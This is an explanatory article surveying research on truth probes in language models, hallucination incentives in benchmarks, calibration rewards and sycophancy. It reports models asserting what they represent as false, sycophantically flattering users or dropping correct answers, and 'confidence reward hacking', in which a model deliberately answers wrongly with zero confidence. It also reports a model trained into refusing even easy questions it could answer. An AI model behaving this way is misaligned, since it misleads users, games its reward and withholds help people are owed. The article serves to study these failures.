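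To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a miniature language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a fixed share of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, a program picks both at random. True and false texts otherwise look the same, so telling them apart requires knowing the facts.

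The first pair helps the model predict the last token. After "France, Paris, Churchill", a model that has memorised the facts can predict "British" with near certainty. After "France, Oslo, Churchill", the last token is random, so the best prediction gives every attribute equal probability.

Suppose that 80% of the texts are true. A model that ignores the first pair will always give the correct attribute a probability of about 80% and divide the other 20% among all the attributes. In true texts, this costs log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, compared with a model that uses the first pair. In false texts, the token that appears gets only a fifth of the probability it should have, which costs log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The average cost is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. If ρ is the share of true texts and there are very many attributes, the general formula is

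gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no question is. The gain is highest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true and to zero when all of them are. The cross-entropy loss therefore rewards a model for distinguishing true texts from false ones, but only because that helps it predict the next token.

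### How the separation arises

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on texts about 512 subjects, 99% of them true. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. A truth direction appeared much later and quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability in false texts, which lowered its loss.

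The second phase began later when a larger share of the texts was true. It still occurred at 99.9%, but not at 100%.

The separation in the one-layer model arises as follows:

1. Before predicting the last token, the model adds together contributions from the first subject and the first attribute.
2. Training has made the contributions of a matching pair point in roughly opposite directions. "France" and "Paris" therefore nearly cancel, while "France" and "Oslo" do not.
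3. The network then normalises the resulting list of numbers, rescaling it to a standard length. The list is shorter after a true pair, so normalisation makes its remaining numbers larger.
4. Larger numbers lead to a more confident prediction, which pays off because the last token of a true text is predictable.

For example, one number in the list might mark the token's position and always equal 1 before normalisation. If the whole list has a length of 1.4 after a true pair and 2.4 after a false one, normalisation would turn that number into 0.71 after a true pair and 0.42 after a false one. A probe could separate true from false texts with this number alone. Before normalisation, the researchers' probes did no better than chance, and the researchers proved that no linear probe could do better at that stage in a simplified version of the network.

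The mechanism checks whether the text matches what the model has memorised. In the miniature language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If nearly all the training texts had paired France with Rome, the same mechanism would have marked "France, Rome" as true.

### Evidence from ordinary text

The hypothesis depends on how people write, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in 2,913 articles. Annotators had labelled each event in the articles as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or less definite. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. Two such events from the same article had both not happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

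This evidence is weaker than it seems because the labels describe events, not the accuracy of the article. An article that correctly reports that a bridge did not collapse and that nobody died contains two denied events and no false statement. The figures show that denials cluster, but not whether falsehoods do, although it would be surprising if conspiracy theories were scattered evenly across the web.

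Tests on existing models support the hypothesis more directly. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability of the correct last word. The correct word was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. They then shifted the model's activations along the line from the average false statement to the average true one, which generally made the correct word more probable, even after false sentences. People who put false claims in their prompts may therefore get less accurate answers, because the model continues the kind of text it has been given.

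They also examined copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its pretraining. Each test used four factual statements, and they used a probe to predict whether the statements before the last one were true or false. The probe's score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

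| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.329 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Memorisation again came mostly before the truth signal, but the two phases overlapped and there was no sudden jump. The signal in this model built up gradually over many layers, and normalisation did not seem to create it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and expect larger models to use others as well.

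### Truthful and untruthful personas

A related idea is that models learn personas, the kinds of author who appear in the training text. Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some personas are truthful and others are not, and that a model can recognise them by their style. An encyclopaedia, for example, is written differently from a casual social media post. The miniature language shows that a model does not need style to tell true texts from false ones, since its texts differ only in their facts.

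If personas control what a model asserts, its assertions could change while its representation of the facts stays the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having Llama-3.3-70B play people from the past. When playing Charles Darwin, for instance, the model should accept that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They placed each statement on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones.

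Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the historical person 98.4% of the time, but it moved false statements that the person would have believed up the scale by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model state one of these falsehoods and then challenged the claim, the model stood by it only 14.2% of the time. So the model was asserting things that its activations still represented as largely false, as in the flat-earth example in the first section.

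In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Models trained this way treated statements that denied or praised historical atrocities as more true, by 0.28 on the same scale, and they defended false claims 56% of the time. These figures come from different statements than the historical-character results, so the two can't be compared cleanly. But they suggest that later training can change what a model represents as true as well as what it says.

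### One truth direction or many?

A probe that works on one subject may fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of statement, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
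- Ethical: judgements about whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. They also transferred well between the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, which the researchers counted as lies. They compared these with cases where the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

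In another test, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of statement failed here too. A probe trained on this role-play scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false ones above true ones. It had probably learned to recognise whether a statement fitted the instructions.

However, a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them. The model therefore has at least one direction that separates truth from falsehood in all these settings, even though training on a single kind of data doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues repeatedly found a direction, removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They found that some directions worked for every kind of statement, others for a few kinds, and some for only one.

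The combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may not. It is also unclear whether the sycophantic answers were lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model might come to represent the professor's answer as correct. The researchers kept only cases where the model had been fairly confident at first, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

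Post-training made sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements, excluding ethical ones, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. This comparison used slightly different probe settings, which may explain why the chat score is above 0.55. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only under some probe settings. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, though they did not test whether one causes the other.

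### Does the model use these directions?

A probe can extract information that the network never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can get accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions or invest according to them. For the same reason, a direction that predicts truth should count as something like a belief only if it affects what the model does.

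Ying and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama by shifting its activations along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in its natural logarithm), while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07).

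These effects were small and mostly strengthened or weakened answers the model already favoured. The model may not use the general direction itself, which could be a mixture of several specific directions that it does use. The general direction could still help someone monitor a model from outside, but it gives little reason to think that a single internal judgement of truth controls what the model asserts.

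### What else a probe might detect

The most basic objection is that a probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth in its training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA-30B, an older model, using simple statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When the researchers negated those sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts only to between 53% and 60%.

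They also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, since exactly one of them is true. These probes were right 50% to 57% of the time. Most had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the requirement equally well.

Later work traces part of this failure to the probes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered sentences instead of reusing ones trained on the originals. With one type of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, negation then made no difference to the probe's performance. The activations had contained the information, but a probe trained mostly on positive sentences did not extract it correctly.

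Other changes did affect the information itself. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, put them in an unusual word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements but did worse on the altered ones, even after training on statements altered in the same way. The less probable the wording was under the model, the harder it generally was to separate true statements from false ones. Translation lowered scores more than this pattern would predict.

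The decline was as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. Using a larger model didn't help either. With the more flexible type of probe, the decline was fastest for the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Some of the changes, such as imitating Yoda's speech from *Star Wars*, were artificial, but many people make typing errors or write in French. Near-perfect scores on short, tidy English sentences are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would work on real conversations.

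Probes trained on one task also often fail on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven sets of questions that included trivia, biology and school mathematics. Probes for similar sets of trivia questions worked on each other's data, but most other combinations did poorly, and the truth directions for different tasks were often almost at right angles. A probe trained on six of the sets also did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

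Ying and colleagues reply that the usual way of comparing directions is misleading because it treats all 8,192 dimensions of their model's activations equally, although the activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of them. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity between two directions accounted for 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the usual measure.

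This reply explains why the angles look so wide, but it doesn't make a probe work on tasks it wasn't trained on. The two studies mostly agree that a probe works on the kinds of data it was trained on. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as seven specialised ones, and the combined probe on Llama also succeeded.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

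A probe whose only labels are "true" and "false" must apply one of them even to statements about things the model has never encountered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Standard probes often classified these confidently as true or false, even when they had an option to indicate uncertainty.

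A probe with a third category, "neither", did much better and transferred better to other subjects. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't mean that the model represents a statement as false. The model may have no information either way. This affects the definition of honesty, because a model that asserts that Staakess is in Marbate is neither contradicting anything it represents nor asserting something it represents as true. The same is probably true of most invented birthdays.

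Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations along the truth direction. This affected the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, which suggests that the models use the signal. They found each direction using statements about a single subject, so the result fits the finding on Llama that specific directions have more influence than general ones.

### Truth or agreement with the training text

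Even a probe that worked perfectly might be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list alternatives that would pass most tests, including "commonly believed", "asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers need correct labels, so they choose uncontroversial statements, for which all these properties coincide with truth.

Several results suggest that the training text matters a lot. Truth directions that work for geography also work for fiction, where "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true because he flies in the story. In a more direct test, *Social Priors* (2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about why people use chatbots. The main motive was to help others, to exploit them, to advance one's own goals or simply to finish a task, depending on the set.

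The researchers had fitted a truth direction to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. In each copy, the account it had trained on scored as more true along this direction than the other three did. The four accounts disagree about the main motive, so at most one can be right, and the truth direction followed the text each copy had trained on.

This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that training does not filter out errors that follow a consistent rule. But a claim's agreement with the text may depend on more than how often it appears. A model trained on both conspiracy forums and encyclopaedias can learn that claims from the encyclopaedias fit with the rest of its text and claims from the forums don't. It could then represent a popular misconception as false, even if most people who mention it believe it. Haller and colleagues found that probes could separate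 true from false answers on TruthfulQA with an AUC of at least 0.75, although a probe trained on those questions may partly rely on their tone.

A decisive test would use questions that nearly all the training text is wrong about but that the model could answer correctly from other things it has learned. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports the modest reading that models represent something close to "well supported by the training text". That is enough to make honesty a meaningful property, and on well-documented subjects, what the text supports will usually be true. But it doesn't prevent mistakes that the whole written record shares.

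### A default of not answering

A model that can tell familiar things from unfamiliar ones can decline to answer questions about the unfamiliar ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper traces the model's answers through "features", patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which switch the first ones off.

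The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answers that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. Activating them gave the model no information about Batkin, but removed what had kept it from guessing.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. This kind of mistake is most likely with obscure questions about well-known people, because the name is familiar even when the model can't recall the answer.

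## Exams that reward guessing and rewards that penalise it

Developers can reward correct answers directly in later training, which counts against premise 3, the claim that later training changes nothing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 59.0% to 70.5%. But rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing.

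### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right:

- "I don't know" scores 0.
- The guess scores *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* on average, which is never less than 0.

Guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever *q*, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero. For a stranger's birthday, *q* is 1/365. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and would still outrank a model that always abstained.

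In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science and of programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations, so guessing may still score higher than abstaining.

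Grading that counts only correct answers can rank a less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. This grading ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the tests shape models' behaviour even if nobody trains on them directly. This plausibly explains why hallucinations persist, but the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and they did not measure how much of the problem the leaderboards cause.

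### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as several national exams do or once did. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

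*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at 75% it breaks even. The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure.

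The *Nature* version calls any question that states its scoring an "open rubric". It also describes an equivalent scheme that may be easier to follow, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Stating the penalty matters because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up weight limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often abstains will do better under one scoring system and a model that guesses will do better under another. A model given the penalty can adjust how often it answers. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions and scored 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower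 earlier because it abstained more, though it was at least as able to find the answers.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the two responses agree. If they don't, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know". The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without and with the check.

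| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Told that errors cost 0 | Told that errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out, but raised every score under the open rubrics. The middle column is a less direct comparison because, when errors carried no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two responses instead of abstaining.

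Reading the rubric did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. As the researchers acknowledge, people also rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so even a model that handles open rubrics well still has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

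### Training on a stated threshold

The same scoring system can serve as a reward in training. Wu and colleagues, whose study first appeared in December 2025, began by picking a random threshold for each training problem, stating it in the prompt and applying the matching penalty. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

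*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training method, GRPO. For each problem, GRPO generates a group of responses and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. To do this, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

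Suppose two of eight responses are right and six are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, the right responses count as +1.73 and the wrong ones as −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

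He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties at high thresholds then threatened to dominate the training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds, which left the break-even point unchanged. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and averaged its results over eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

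The model had therefore learned to respond to the threshold, which Wu and colleagues' version never did. But a user who asks for 90% reliability and gets 81% has not got what they asked for. The right policy earns the highest reward under this scoring system, but the model only partly learns it in training.

### Training a stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence *c*. Software then withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues derived a reward for this by averaging the penalty system over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They first rescaled it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. The average works out as

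- 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer
- −*c*² for a wrong answer

If the model states confidence *c* and its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is 2*cq* − *c*². This is highest when *c* equals *q*, so the reward is a proper scoring rule. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. An accurately stated confidence earns *q*² on average, so the model also gains by being right more often. The reward for each answer is one point if it is right and zero if it is wrong, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

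They applied this reward to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also tried taking the confidence from the "critic", a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems.

The table's second column gives the chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The third gives the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds, divided by the ratio when the model has to answer everything. A value of 2 means that withholding doubtful answers doubled the ratio on average.

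| Model | Right when answering everything | Right answer more confident | Improvement in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 70.6% | ×1.2 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 73.8% | ×1.7 |
| Qwen, rewarded only for correctness | 36.1% | 78.6% | ×1.1 |
| Qwen, rewarded for stated confidence | 39.5% | 90.2% | ×2.2 |
| Qwen, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 88.1% | ×3.3 |

The training taught the small model to tell its good answers from its bad ones better than GPT-5 did, without making it less accurate. This is strong evidence against premise 3. The last column measures each model's improvement over its own starting point, so the small model's larger gain does not make it more reliable than GPT-5. GPT-5 went from about 2.1 right answers for every wrong one to 2.6, while the Qwen model with the critic went from 0.6 to 2.1.

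The skill partly carried over to a different subject. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which were not in its training, the model trained on stated confidence gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. Its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose error was 45 points, but both figures are poor. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its stated confidence was still far too high.

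### Answering wrongly on purpose

A reward for calibration can encourage wrong answers, because the easiest way for a model to be well calibrated is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose the reward consists only of the Brier penalty. A model that states 70% confidence and has a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average. It would lose nothing by giving a surely wrong answer with zero confidence.

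When they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Adding a point for correctness helps only if the Brier penalty is not too heavy. When the penalty counts double, a model that states its true chance *q* earns *q*(2*q* − 1) on average. This is negative when *q* is below 50%, so a deliberate error still scores higher on hard questions. Wu and colleagues derived the reward in which the penalty counts once. Its average is *q*², which is never negative.

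One dataset asked questions about a set of passages from which the researchers had removed two at random, so some answers were missing. The model's accuracy depended on the reward as follows:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, with the Brier penalty counted once | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, with the Brier penalty counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

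The double penalty did proportionally the most damage on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward wiped out accuracy on one mathematics dataset and barely affected it on another, so the theory identifies which rewards encourage cheating but doesn't predict when a model will cheat.

Tan and colleagues prove that a safe reward must be a proper scoring rule, and that the average reward a model gets for stating its true chance of being right must never fall as that chance rises. A reward can meet both conditions and still penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models generally leaned towards the error that was penalised less, so a developer can choose which error to risk.

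### Collapse into constant abstention

Directly penalising wrong answers can instead teach a model to abstain on everything, including questions it could answer well, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training data fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

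The hard questions caused the collapse. Refusing them earns a higher reward than answering, but largely the same weights determine whether the model answers hard and easy questions, so its growing tendency to refuse spread to the easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

A model that has nearly stopped answering has little chance to recover. If *a* is its probability of answering, the push from the reward is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is one half and about 0.008 when *a* is 0.008. Developers usually add a second push back towards the model's original behaviour, but it shrinks by the same factor. The problem is easy to miss in the training record because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress.

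A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps. It gave no answers for roughly 6,000 steps and then began answering again, though the researchers ran this experiment only once.

They propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and software applies the confidence threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. The reward combines a proper scoring rule with a bonus for correctness. They argue that the bonus should carry more weight, because with equal weights a model that has reached zero accuracy and zero confidence has no incentive to improve.

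Under this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence cleared the threshold on around 80% of questions, up from 47%. The researchers used a probe to read the confidence from the model's activations, so the result does not show that confidence stated in words would work equally well.

Penalties do not always lead to collapse. Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they cite other groups that reduced hallucinations with a penalty of 1. He and colleagues' model also learned to abstain selectively. But the cases of collapse show that the correct scoring formula is not enough by itself.

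### What current models do when they don't know

Benchmarks that penalise errors now show how commercial models differ in their willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score adds 1 for each right answer, subtracts 1 for each wrong one and counts abstentions as 0, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

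In the first results, published in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score slightly above zero. Grok 4 gave the most right answers, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement lists as 28% in one place and 26% in another.

The hallucination rate has a particular meaning here:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

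The formula leaves out right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

A tiny model could achieve a very low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. Suppose it answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 right. With 30 wrong answers and 950 abstentions, its hallucination rate is 30/980, or 3.1%, yet 60% of its answers are wrong. A large model that gets 680 questions right, gets 160 wrong and abstains on 160 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although 81% of its answers are right. The main score ranks the large model higher, at 52 compared with −1 for the tiny one.

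As of 1 November 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Version 1.1 omits questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so comparing them with 2025 scores understates the improvement. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

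The published figures and the formulas allow a closer comparison of two of the leaders, up to rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Right among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is right on a larger share of the questions it answers. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. If each error loses 3 points, as at a threshold of 0.75, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by about 45 to 2, though Claude Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the question stated that penalty.

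### Easy questions, every time

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions, on which abstaining is often the best response. On easy questions, people reasonably expect a right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures how far models fall short of this. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

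The benchmark's strictest score counts a group as solved only if a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and variants. Small error rates compound under this rule, as they do in LeCun's formula for long answers. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets sixteen attempts in a row right only 61% of the time.

The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their scores on the strict measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from a missing ability. The strict score is more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task, since the software must get similar cases right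 repeatedly.

Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five existing models had got wrong in four attempts, and they favoured failures that people would find absurd, so these figures are not error rates for easy questions in general. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with mistakes involving text and symbols.

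## Confessions: training a model to report on its own answers

Developers need an answer key to reward a model for correct answers or calibrated confidence. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to comfort a friend or improve a business plan, don't have one, so developers also train models on people's approval. Because people sometimes approve of falsehoods, a model may learn to assert something other than what it represents as true. This is a failure of honesty, and it can affect even a model that seldom makes factual mistakes.

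### Approval and sycophancy

Sycophancy means changing an answer to agree with what the user appears to believe. A user can sometimes cause it just by asking "Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items after such a challenge, depending on the model and the wording.

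People reward sycophancy. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues ran nearly 12,000 social prompts through 11 leading models (Fortune, 2026). Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when Reddit users had judged the poster wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In further experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the models that gave them more, according to Mountain View Voice's *Overly agreeable AI models shown to harm people's judgment* (2026). They also became surer that they were right and less likely to apologise. Training on such ratings will tend to produce flattery unless another part of the reward counteracts it.

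In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o a few days after release. Users had complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings (Gubailovsky, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, 2026). In its own account, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's personality should be enough to stop a launch.

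Approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. A 2023 experiment found almost no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, while later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. But a 2026 study of the open model OLMo-3 found a direction for sycophancy in its activations very early in pretraining, and post-training left that direction unchanged.

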